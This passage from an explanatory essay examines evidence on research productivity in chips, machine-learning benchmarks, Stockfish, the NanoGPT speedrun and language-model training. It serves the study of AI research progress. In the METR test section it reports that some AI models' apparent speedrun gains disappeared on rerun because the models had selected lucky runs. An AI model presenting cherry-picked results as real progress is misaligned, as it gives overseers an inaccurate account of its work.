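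Patents per dollar are also closer to DeLong's absolute progress than to percentage growth. If every patent adds an idea of the same size to the stock, the growth equation implies that patents per researcher rise when β is below 1 and fall when it is above 1. The rise in patents per dollar therefore conflicts with the β of about 3 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy. It fits their β of 0.2 for chips, even though percentage growth per researcher fell steeply there.

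#### Rivalry between companies

Research can also pay well for each company while adding little to the economy. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) estimate that an extra dollar American manufacturers invested in research brought in about twice as much additional revenue in recent years as in the 1970s. They argue that managers would surely have noticed if their research were losing 8% to 10% of its productivity every year, yet companies kept spending more on it. Growing demand could explain the increased spending, as Bloom and colleagues argued for chips.

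Ando and colleagues' own explanation is that companies make one another's technology obsolete faster. A company should keep adding research until the return on the last dollar equals its cost. That cost depends on interest rates, the after-tax price of research, and how quickly the results lose value. Interest rates and after-tax prices fell, so they infer that results must be losing value more quickly. Their example is VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program that lost its lead when Lotus introduced a better one.

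This is hard to reconcile with the account in Asterisk, in which leading companies are too secure and lagging ones can't catch up. Both could be partly right if the leaders do most of the displacing, and Ando and colleagues find that research raises output more at market leaders than at young and small companies. But the two accounts imply different remedies, and the evidence doesn't yet strongly favor either.

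#### Why chips are less exposed to this objection

For the economy as a whole, the market explanation would mean that the measured r is too low. If weak competition held growth below what new ideas would otherwise have produced, total factor productivity understates the growth of ideas.

Chips are harder to explain this way. A processor has the same number of transistors whether it sells a thousand units or a hundred million, so sluggish customers or misallocated market share can't directly explain why each percentage point of growth in density took more research. Weak competition could have made a dominant company less efficient, but the estimate for chips covers dozens of companies. Asterisk itself calls Moore's law perhaps the most compelling evidence in the original study.

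The same distinction applies to AI researchers. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* observes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the way to revive growth is to add more researchers, including AI ones. If the obstacle lies in markets, adding many AI researchers could produce many more inventions but raise national growth only modestly. An AI company that discovers a cheaper way to train its own models faces fewer market obstacles, because it can adopt the method without finding a buyer.

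### Whether the spending was really research

Many governments give tax relief for research, so companies have a reason to label ordinary engineering as research. If this became more common over time, research effort would appear to grow faster than it did. Suppose a quarter of the chip research recorded for 2014 was relabeled engineering, and none of the research recorded for 1971 was. Effort would then have risen 13.5-fold instead of 18-fold, and r would be about 5.7. Mislabeling would explain the whole decline in research productivity only if it covered about 94% of the 2014 spending.

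Company reports can also miss research. Ekerdt and Wu note that some fast-growing companies, including Walmart, report none. They instead used a survey that asks graduates about their main activity at work, and counted only scientists, engineers and people in related jobs who answered "research" or "development". By this count, the number of American researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, broadly in line with Bloom and colleagues' spending-based measure for the economy. Relabeling for tax purposes is unlikely to explain both trends. But the survey began only in 1993, so the earlier figures rely on how many people in each occupation did research in later years.

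Spending on chips also covers work that has little to do with density. Nintil asks whether companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices have ever made a chip that belongs on a Moore's law chart. The blog also considers whether Intel, which dominates the spending figures, had become worse at research. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while that of its rival AMD rose only 2.4-fold. After 2016, AMD's processors became about six times as fast on one test, and Intel's only 1.5 times as fast. But AMD was starting from behind. It also relied on TSMC to manufacture its chips, so its budget leaves out much of the research it benefited from.

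To set chip design aside, Nintil added up the research budgets of TSMC and the makers of chipmaking equipment. Their combined spending rose more than 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. Dividing by graduate wages leaves an eight-fold rise in effort, or about 10.5% a year, and adjusting for consumer prices gives almost the same result. That growth rate would put r at about 3.3 if density grew at its usual 35%. TSMC was a young company in 1995, so the figure probably overstates how fast the whole industry's effort grew, but nothing in it suggests that design work or Intel's troubles created the decline.

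The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* notes that a growing variety of products can also make research productivity appear to fall. Looking at chips alone removes most of this problem, but some of it remains within the industry. This is one reason estimates of r vary with whose research is counted.

### Results from other countries

Research productivity has also fallen outside the United States. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the method used for the United States to three decades of company data from China and Germany and found declines in both. In a later version, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, Böing and Hünermund (2023) put the annual decline at 5.2% in Germany and 23.8% in China. At those rates, research productivity halves in about 13 years in Germany, the same as in the American economy, and in about three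 years in China.

The Chinese figure is probably weak evidence about how hard new ideas are to find. Chinese companies could grow quickly at first by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and this gets harder as they approach the frontier. Many of them were also building up research departments from almost nothing. Chips also show that a fast decline in research productivity doesn't imply a low r.

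Ekerdt and Wu find a similar pattern across 18 developed countries. The number of researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010, while average productivity growth stayed near 1% a year until 2000 and then dropped. Researchers' share of the population also doubled, so the added researchers may have been less able, which could have contributed to the decline in research productivity in these countries as well as in the United States. These results make it unlikely that something peculiar to American data or policy caused the decline, but they don't show how much of it would remain if the added researchers were as able as the earlier ones.

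## Machine-learning benchmarks: record scores set against a growing number of authors

Machine-learning researchers compare their models on benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems such as photographs to classify, and keep public lists of the best scores. The field has no single measure of progress like the number of transistors on a chip. Tamay Besiroglu, later a co-founder of Epoch AI, used such lists in a 2020 dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, to apply the chip study's method to AI.

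The dissertation covers 93 benchmarks. Besiroglu estimated research input from publications and compared it with the improvement in scores, using a growth model of the kind Jones introduced, with separate terms for duplication and rising difficulty. Research productivity fell in each subfield, and Besiroglu found strong signs of duplication. If that is right, a smaller workforce would have reduced progress in machine learning by less than the fall in productivity suggests.

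One likely cause of duplication is that researchers seldom publish failures. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that other teams then spend time testing similar methods that also don't work.

Publications are an unreliable measure of research effort, though. The same paper cites two counts that grew at very different rates. AI-related publications of all kinds rose from about 200,000 in 2010 to almost 500,000 in 2021, or about 8% a year. A monthly count of new papers doubled every 23 months, which is about 36% a year with continuous compounding. For the same gain in scores, the first count gives an r more than four times as high as the second.

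### What a percentage gain means on a benchmark

The chip method needs a percentage growth rate, and benchmark scores don't have an obvious one. Suppose the best model's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, with each step taking the same time. One measure of progress is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Another is the number of questions answered per mistake, which is one divided by the error rate.

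| Error rate | Accuracy | Growth in accuracy | Questions per mistake | Growth in questions per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | | 10 | |
| 5% | 95% | 5.6% | 20 | 100% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 2.6% | 40 | 100% |

If research effort doubles over each step, research productivity falls by 76% from the first step to the second when progress is measured by accuracy, and by 50% when it is measured by questions per mistake. The choice of measure affects r much more. Questions per mistake double whenever effort doubles, so r is 1. Accuracy rises by only 8% in total while effort quadruples, so r is about 0.06. Using the square of questions per mistake would give an r of 2.

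Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so its growth has to stop eventually, however good the research is. Questions per mistake has no such limit in principle, but errors in the answer key can impose one. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model still appears to make mistakes on 2% of the questions. The avoidable error rate in the example then falls from 8% to 3% to 0.5%, by factors of 2.7 and 6, so progress seems to speed up.

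*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that nearly half of the language-model benchmarks it examined were saturated, meaning that they could no longer separate the best models, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. For many purposes, a better measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computing a given level of capability requires. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that it improves about sixfold a year.

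A record score also doesn't show what produced it. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) points out that teams often change several things at once, and that competition for records favors teams with the most computing power and data. A study that counts only researchers may therefore credit them with progress that came from bigger computers.

### Separating researchers from computing

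Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, tried to separate the two. They collected 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 and tested on two computer-vision benchmarks: ImageNet, where a model names the object in a photograph, and MS COCO, where it also locates objects. These models predate the dominance of large language models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

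They measured progress by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In the example above, that ratio goes from 9 to 19 to 39, so it roughly doubles at each step. They compared each model's score with the typical score of the baseline models in other papers of the time.

To measure the researchers' contribution, the study used a neural network trained on about 49,000 machine-learning papers. The network turned each team's track records and institutions into a single number, which the study calls human capital, and used it to predict a paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference. Human capital predicted those outcomes much better than earlier citations or publication counts did.

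With both benchmarks pooled, doubling a project's computing was associated with an 11 to 13% larger improvement, and doubling its human capital with a 21 to 23% larger one. Under standard assumptions about competition and substitution, a laboratory with these returns should spend between 29% and 44% of its budget on computing, depending on the benchmark and the version of the model. In American academic science and engineering, equipment usually accounts for less than 20%.

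These are shares of an efficient budget. Computing's share of the progress itself could differ from 29 to 44%, because it also depends on how fast each input grew. The split is also less reliable than it looks, because human capital has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge. Stretching the network's scale so that a given difference between teams doubled in percentage terms would halve the measured return to human capital and raise computing's share.

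The study can't settle the question of duplication either. Doubling both inputs raised a project's improvement by only 34 to 39%, but this is the effect of making one project bigger, and two separate teams might do better or worse. Because the analysis compares models from the same period, it also largely leaves out whether progress was getting harder over time.

### An index built from thousands of benchmarks

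Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, studied a longer period, with some data going back five decades. Because scores on individual benchmarks have a ceiling, they built an index of the state of the art from Papers With Code, a public database of machine-learning results. It covers 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, though only 1,106 have ten or more entries.

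The index works somewhat like a stock market index. Douglas and Verstyuk average the improvements in the records broken each day, giving more weight to benchmarks with more entries. They multiply this average by the number of records broken that day and divide by the number of benchmarks added in the past year. This gives the day's growth, which they compound over time. Because new benchmarks keep being added, the index can continue to rise after old ones reach their ceilings.

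But the problem of units remains. The formula uses the percentage rise for scores where higher is better and the percentage cut for errors. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% therefore counts as a 50% improvement if the database lists errors, but as 5.6% if it lists accuracy. The next halving, to 2.5%, counts as 50% or 2.6%. The index also rises faster when researchers break more records, even if the average improvement stays the same. To that extent, it measures how busy the field is, which is closer to research effort than to progress.

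They measured labor by the number of Americans employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. To measure computing, they divided national investment in computers by the price of computing speed and summed the results over the years, with an allowance for depreciation. Both series cover far more than AI, so using them requires assuming that AI's share stayed constant.

They combined the two in a standard production function:

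output = productivity × computing^0.2 × labor^0.8

The exponents come from 2017 data on American companies that provide research services, not from AI data. These companies spent about 80% of their value added on pay, and in a competitive market this share equals the exponent on labor. That left only a constant to fit for each measure of output. With these exponents, doubling the workforce raises output by 74%, and doubling computing raises it by 15%.

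Computing still accounts for much of the growth because it grew so fast. It doubled about every two years, or 35% a year, and a fifth of that is 7 percentage points. The table repeats this calculation for each measure. Its last row replaces the national computing series with the training compute of landmark AI models, which doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022, according to an estimate that Douglas and Verstyuk cite.

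| Measure of output | Growth per year | Computing's contribution | Left for labor and productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers and patents | 7% | 7 points | about 0 |
| Index, with national computing | 23–28% | 7 points | 16–21 points |
| Index, with training compute of landmark models | 23–28% | 28 points | 0 or less |

In the first row, computing alone explains a doubling of papers and patents every ten years. But the number of computer scientists was growing too, and the formula gives labor four times the weight of computing. Unless computing grew more slowly than the first row assumes, productivity must have fallen. The data are consistent with a fall, since papers and patents were mostly above the model's predictions in the early decades and below them in the last one. Douglas and Verstyuk mention that computing may instead have mattered less in the early years than the 2017 figures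 imply.

The index has the opposite problem. Labor could fill the gap in the second row only if the workforce had grown by at least 20% a year, far faster than the occupation did. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that their series misses a shift of computing toward AI. Sales by Nvidia, the main supplier of AI processors, rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computers in 2010 to 18% in 2022. The last row shows that faster growth in computing could explain the whole rise in the index, but the added researchers would then seem to have contributed nothing.

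So labor contributes anywhere from nothing to most of the growth, depending on which series is used. The model's fit doesn't help much in choosing between them. The model explains 93% of the variation in patents and 73% of the variation in the index, but the index has only 14 yearly observations, and smooth trends are weak evidence of causation.

The formula also assumes a value for r, which matters most for feedback loops. Its exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the output. On a steady path, this is the same as setting r to 1 for the two inputs together, exactly at the threshold for accelerating growth. Applied to the index, the formula also implies that AI would stop improving if both inputs stayed fixed, unless productivity rose for some other reason, whereas in the growth equation used for chips, a fixed workforce keeps making progress.

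### Team sizes, reference lists and narrowing topics

Other researchers have looked in papers for signs that research is getting harder. Papers show how researchers work, which may help explain a change in productivity, but measuring that change also requires data on how much the technology improved.

Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for a growing "burden of knowledge", in which each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so researchers specialize and work in larger teams. Harrison examined 5,186 papers from 12 long-standing AI journals and conferences and 1,422 well-cited preprints, covering 1983 to 2023. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, and rose faster among the preprints.

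A commenter objected that publishing customs could explain this, because graduate students now face pressure to produce more papers and can do so by joining more teams. The commenter also suspected that the number of AI papers was growing faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find. Harrison conceded that the original wording was too strong and that the evidence justified only a small change in belief, but pointed out that teams of inventors on patents have also grown, which academic customs can't explain.

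If the burden is real, it may not affect AI systems in the same way. Harrison suggests that an AI able to read all the relevant papers at once would avoid it.

AI tools make publication counts even harder to interpret. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that scientists whose work uses AI publish about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption reduces the range of topics that scientists study by nearly 5%. Some of the gap in output may reflect existing differences between scientists who adopt AI and those who don't. Whatever the cause, the extra papers do not imply a proportional increase in progress.

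In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, a much larger study of what computer scientists choose to work on, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers were spread across keywords. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It stayed flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55%, and 54% of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI.

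Lu and colleagues also tracked when ideas entered and fell out of use, counting a noun as a new idea once it appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years running. The number of new ideas surged after the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer, then declined each time. The number of ideas in use fell more steeply after the second surge. Lu and colleagues see another decline beginning after the arrival of large language models, but say the period is too short to be sure.

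They interpret this to mean that a big breakthrough draws in so many researchers that it uses up the variety needed for the next one. In terms of the growth equation, crowding into one topic could increase duplication now and make later progress harder. But nouns are a crude measure of ideas, because a field can make great progress on an old noun such as "attention", and a new noun may be only a product name.

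The sharp break in 2017 may also depend on the method. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers and found that computer science had been getting less diverse at an almost constant rate since well before large language models. The decline appears to have slowed slightly since 2021.

Despite the narrowing, AI has continued to improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The clearest gains were in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Concentrating on one approach may even have helped, by letting thousands of researchers improve the same design. The harm that Lu and colleagues fear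 would appear only later, if that design stops improving and few people have been working on alternatives.

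## Chess engines, solvers and training contests: software with a public record of every improvement

Open software projects keep better records of progress than most fields do. Developers publish each change with its date and the gain it brought, and some projects also log their experiments. Anyone can run an old version and a new one on the same machine to measure the gain from better software separately from the gain from faster hardware, which benchmark scores often combine.

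The chess engine Stockfish gained about 675 Elo points between 2013 and 2026, according to *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of public discoveries by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Elo is a rating scale on which a larger gap between two players means more wins for the stronger one. To measure progress, a third party plays every development version of Stockfish 20,000 times against the same frozen opponent on the same machine. Developers credited a language model in only one change in the program's history, a July 2026 patch that made it 0.6% faster, so the gains recorded come almost entirely from human research.

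The records rarely include the hours people worked, so researchers still have to find another measure of effort.

### Stockfish: counting tests instead of people

Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a platform that distributes test games among many computers. When a developer proposes a change, the computers play the changed version against the current one to see whether it is stronger.

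This measure counts tests, so it rises when developers propose more changes, but also when the project has more computers. If tests per developer increased over the period, the number of developers grew more slowly than the number of tests, and the same calculation using the number of developers would give a higher r.

To measure progress, they converted Elo points into speed. A chess engine plays better when it has more time to think, so a stronger program can match an older one while using less computing. Their formula, which a major contributor to Stockfish recommended, is:

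efficiency gain = e^(Elo gain / 143)

A gain of 99 points counts as a doubling of efficiency, so a version 198 points stronger than its predecessor would need a quarter of the computing to play equally well.

By these measures, efficiency grew by 55% a year and effort by 23% a year. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, but Erdil and colleagues got 0.825 when they fitted the full growth equation to the same data. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, the threshold above which progress speeds up in a technology that supplies its own research labor.

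### Why dividing growth rates gives too high an answer

If the developers had run a constant 1,000 tests a day for ten years while the engine kept improving, effort would have grown by 0%, and dividing by zero would give an infinite r. The division fails because it treats all progress as the result of growth in effort, although constant effort also produces progress.

On a steady path this doesn't matter, because rising difficulty exactly offsets rising effort. But a young project with many easy improvements available can grow much faster than its steady rate for years. The estimates for Stockfish show how large the error can be:

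1. The fitted values are λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, so r = 0.392/0.476, or about 0.82.
2. With effort growing by 23% a year, the steady growth rate of efficiency is 0.82 × 23%, or 19%.
3. The measured growth rate was 55%, nearly three times as high.
4. Most of that growth was therefore temporary, but dividing 55% by 23% treats it all as permanent.

The next table puts the fitted values into the growth equation, leaving out random variation. Growth starts at 164% a year, the starting rate needed for an average of 55% over ten years.

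| Years since the start | Current growth rate | Average growth so far | Average divided by 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 105% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 43% | 75% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 30% | 55% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 22% | 40% | 1.7 |

The true r is 0.82 in every row. After 20 years, the current growth rate is close to its steady level, but the division still gives twice the true r.

The error depends partly on λ. Erdil and colleagues show that the division works well if effort keeps rising and λ is large, because the most recent and largest efforts then account for most of the progress. With a λ as low as 0.39, the smaller efforts of earlier years matter almost as much, so cumulative effort grows much faster than annual effort.

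We can roughly estimate from the same numbers that if the number of tests had stayed at its initial level, efficiency would have risen about 97-fold in ten years instead of 245-fold. Measured in doublings, that is 83% of the progress. Stockfish depended less on growing effort than chips did, even though its r is much lower, because it was still making early gains and because extra tests added relatively little.

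### What the full model does instead

Erdil and colleagues used daily counts of tests and 255 observations of Stockfish's strength. Their model predicts the gain between one observation and the next, based on the number of tests run in that interval and the efficiency already reached. They therefore don't have to assume that the project was on a steady path.

The model also has a random component that allows occasional large jumps, such as Stockfish's in 2020, when it began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. If the model allowed only small, regular variations, fitting that jump would have distorted the estimates of λ or β.

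They chose the parameter values that made the observed history most probable, then repeated the fit 100 times on simulated or resampled data to see how much the estimates varied. The standard error of r was 0.15. Zero is more than five standard errors below the estimate of r, while 1 is about 1.2 standard errors above it. As a rule of thumb, values within two standard errors of the estimate are plausible, a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. The data therefore support a positive return to testing but can't show which side of the threshold Stockfish is on.

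The chess data, unlike the data on the American economy, offer some evidence that effort influenced progress at all. A model that includes effort, measured by the number of tests, fits the data better than one that leaves it out. If the number of tests had made no difference, the probability of so large an improvement in fit would have been about 0.4%. Erdil and colleagues also fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model that included effort.

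Chess data are better for separating λ from β than data for the American economy because effort and progress move less closely together. In the American data, the correlation between effort and productivity is 0.974, so 67 years of observations provide about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. Fishtest activity rises and falls more irregularly, so we can see whether progress follows.

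This still doesn't prove that more testing caused faster progress. Developers may run more tests when they expect the engine to improve, for example after someone finds a promising new method. Economists would normally look for something that changed the number of tests without otherwise affecting Stockfish, such as an unrelated donation of computers, but Erdil and colleagues could not find one.

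The measure of progress is also uncertain. By the same conversion formula, the 675 points in METR's series amount to growth of about 36% a year, compared with 55% in the other series. Part of the gap may be due to a slowdown in recent years, which a positive β would predict, but the two series also come from different tests.

### Four fields with one observation each

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an overall rate of improvement. They measured effort by the number of authors who had published on each subject.

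Computer vision programs interpret images. Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning measures how little practice a program needs to learn a task by trial and error. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, within a set of limits.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Ratio of growth rates | Median r | 90% interval |
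|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement-learning sample efficiency | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

One observation can't determine three parameters, so they used a Bayesian method. They began with a wide range of possible values, giving r a 90% chance of lying between about 0.03 and 37.5, then gave more weight to the values that fitted the observation. This narrowed the range considerably, but the result still depends on the starting assumptions.

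One of those assumptions is that each field was probably growing at close to its steady rate. A single figure for 10 or 20 years can't show whether growth was much faster at the beginning, as the model implies it was for Stockfish. The medians for vision and reinforcement learning are very close to the simple ratios, so they may contain much of the same error. The method also allowed only positive values of λ and β, so the fact that the intervals exclude zero is not evidence that researchers made a difference.

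The SAT interval is the only one entirely above 1, but Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time rather than measuring it directly. They combined the usual pace of Moore's law with a paper's statement that software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

The interval for linear programming includes r values as different as 0.25 and 3.1. Doubling the workforce would eventually raise efficiency by 19% at the lower value and more than eightfold at the higher one. The intervals for vision and reinforcement learning also include values on both sides of 1. The medians are above 1, but that doesn't establish that the true values are, and all four fields could have the same r, for example 2.

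### The NanoGPT speedrun

AI agents now take part in some public contests that only people used to enter. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, contestants try to train a small language model to predict text to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model has 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The winning code is public, so each contestant can build on the last record.

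By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) used an AI coding agent to help classify the records by the originality and source of each idea. Techniques copied directly from elsewhere sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing techniques by a further factor of 3.0, and inventions by a further factor of 1.6.

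Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention. This was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model during training, which developers of much larger models later adopted. About a third of the records after the first 20 came from inventions. The early progress took the contestants little work because other people had already done the research, so counting only the contestants' hours would understate the effort behind it.

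Four of the 77 records credited both an AI system and a person. One system combined two calculations to save time, another improved how the processors used memory, and a third improved how they shared the work. The fourth found that the code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four records as deep. But most recent human records weren't deep either, and the public history doesn't show how much guidance the AI systems had, how much computing they used or how often they failed. Four successes are too few to establish that AI systems have shallower ideas than people.

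### What people and agents achieve for the same money

METR (2026) introduced the "expenditure horizon" in July to compare the costs of an agent and people. It is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets, and people are better value on larger ones.

The researchers first estimated how much human labor the improvements required. Two leading contributors said they had spent about 142 hours on six records that together improved the training time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. The researchers then used an AI model to estimate the hours spent on every record from its code and discussion. After correcting for the model's tendency to guess too low, they arrived at about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

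METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for the whole contest is probably too low, because it excludes outside research and most of the time people spent thinking or talking about ideas. One contributor put that background work at about 500 hours.

Rough estimates put the cost of a 1% gain at about the same level as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This suggests that β was close to 0 over that range, but it covers only one doubling of speed. If β had been 0.476, as in Stockfish, the cost would have risen by 39%, and the estimates might be too rough to show a rise of that size. METR doubts that the cost would stay level over a wider range.

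METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve record 78, from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs, because the models had selected lucky runs. Four newer models made real improvements, with horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, gaining about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

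The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the two leading models' ideas were acceptable, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The acceptable ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the others worked only very close to the target, for example by freezing part of the model just before it got there.

The horizons depend heavily on the human estimate:

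| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If METR has underestimated human effort by as much as the missing background work suggests, the agents were more useful than the main figures indicate. The agents' costs also included computing for experiments, usually 70 to 90% of the total, while the human figure covers only labor. METR thinks cheaper experiments would have saved money without producing a much larger final gain.

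Agents have done better on a track of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and restricts which parts of the program contestants can change. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 19 existing human records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that by May 2026 two agents had beaten the human baseline on the restricted track after about 10,000 runs. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

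Newer models have since done better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models over 153 runs without human guidance. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the human record, and the newer Fable 5 closed 82%, reaching 2,726 steps. METR's July horizons therefore no longer reflect the best agents, although the two tasks differ too much to convert one result into the other.

### The apple-picking model

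*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for why agents can beat people on a small budget but fall behind on a large one. In the model, possible improvements are like apples on a tree. Agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while people pick more slowly but can reach all of them.

Let s be the share of the remaining gains that agents can reach. Let x be spending on people and y spending on agents, with h and a as the rates at which each finds gains. Then:

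share of gains left = s × e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − s) × e^(−hx)

The first term covers gains that both people and agents can find, and the second covers gains that only people can find. Spending more on agents doesn't shrink the second term.

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements of equal value and agents can reach 30 of them. For $1,000, people find about 1% of all the remaining improvements, while agents find about 10% of the remaining ones they can reach. The table shows how many improvements each approach finds.

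| Total budget | People only | Agents only | Agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| $20,000 | 18 | 26 | 27 |
| $50,000 | 39 | 30 | 46 |
| $100,000 | 63 | 30 | 67 |

People overtake agents at a budget of about $34,000, which is the expenditure horizon in this example. But the best time to switch from agents to people is much earlier, when another dollar spent on agents yields no more improvements than a dollar spent on people. That happens at $13,500, when the agents have found 22 improvements. People would have needed about $25,000 to find as many, so using agents first saves about $11,600.

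The agents save $11,600 once, and that saving doesn't grow even if the project goes on to spend $1 million on people. The human part of the work proceeds at the same proportional rate as before. If the agents were instead added to L in the growth equation, they would keep contributing for as long as they ran. Because the saving happens only once, an agent that does a week's worth of human work may not do two weeks' worth if it runs twice.

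No single value of r can describe such an agent. The usual growth equation uses only the technology's current level to predict what a given amount of effort will achieve. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, the prediction also depends on which gains remain, and an agent's return falls as it uses up the ones it can find.

A better generation of agents can find harder improvements, so each release could bring another burst of progress. If AI improvements also determine how difficult the next generation's discoveries can be, progress can sustain itself without people, but only if enough gains are just slightly too hard for current agents. The model doesn't predict how many are. It also leaves out the help that agents give human researchers, and assumes that human discoveries don't open up new possibilities for agents.

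### How to tell a stall from lasting research ability

A slowdown on its own is weak evidence for the apple-picking model. Any β above 0 makes progress harder as a program improves, even for a researcher with no fixed limit. The best agents in the July study kept improving as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of the budget added a roughly similar gain. Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps after one day and got down to 2,726 in a run lasting 8.7 days. These agents may have been approaching a limit, but they hadn't clearly reached it.

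A stronger test would start with two equally fast versions of a program, one optimized by people and the other partly by agents. According to the growth equation, a fresh agent should make the same progress on both. According to the apple-picking model, it should make less progress on the version agents have already worked on, while people should make equal progress on both.

A fair test of the agents would need unpublished or very recent programs, so that the agents cannot recall the answers, along with a full account of failed attempts and costs. When METR started earlier runs from a record set in 2024, Opus 4.7 recalled later improvements and applied them. None of the models showed signs of recalling improvements made after record 78, but the program that set that record already contained some work by agents, which may have left less for the models to find.

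If agents have a lasting ability to do research and people use them widely, public progress should speed up and stay faster. In August 2026, METR found no clear acceleration in seven series, including Stockfish, NanoGPT and two measures of progress in mixed-integer programming, a harder relative of linear programming. The solver company Gurobi's four annual releases from 2022 to 2025 together made its software only 1.4 times as fast. METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling because agents had set records on several individual problems. Companies may be keeping their best improvements private, or may have spent little on using agents for these projects.

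Contests also don't show how much people achieve with an agent's help. On November 30, 2026, METR announced a pilot study that randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a training program. Random assignment makes it easier to separate the model's effect from the user's skill, which isn't possible with the speedrun's joint records.

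## Language-model training: efficiency gains compared with the growth of research staff

The NanoGPT records show how fast contestants improved the training of one small model. The companies that build the leading language models publish no comparable records, so outsiders have to estimate how quickly the companies' methods improve. They usually measure algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If last year's methods needed 9 × 10^23 operations to reach a certain test score and this year's need 3 × 10^23, efficiency has tripled.

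The most direct way to measure efficiency gains is to reproduce the same old result repeatedly as methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and repeating large training runs with outdated methods would be expensive, so for large models researchers mostly infer efficiency from models that companies trained for other reasons.

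### Efficiency as the gain that compute doesn't explain

Suppose doubling training compute adds 2 points to a model's score if the methods stay the same. A company's 2024 model scores 50. Its 2025 model uses twice the compute and scores 56. The extra compute accounts for 2 of the 6 added points. With the old methods, the other 4 would have required two more doublings of compute, so efficiency has risen fourfold.

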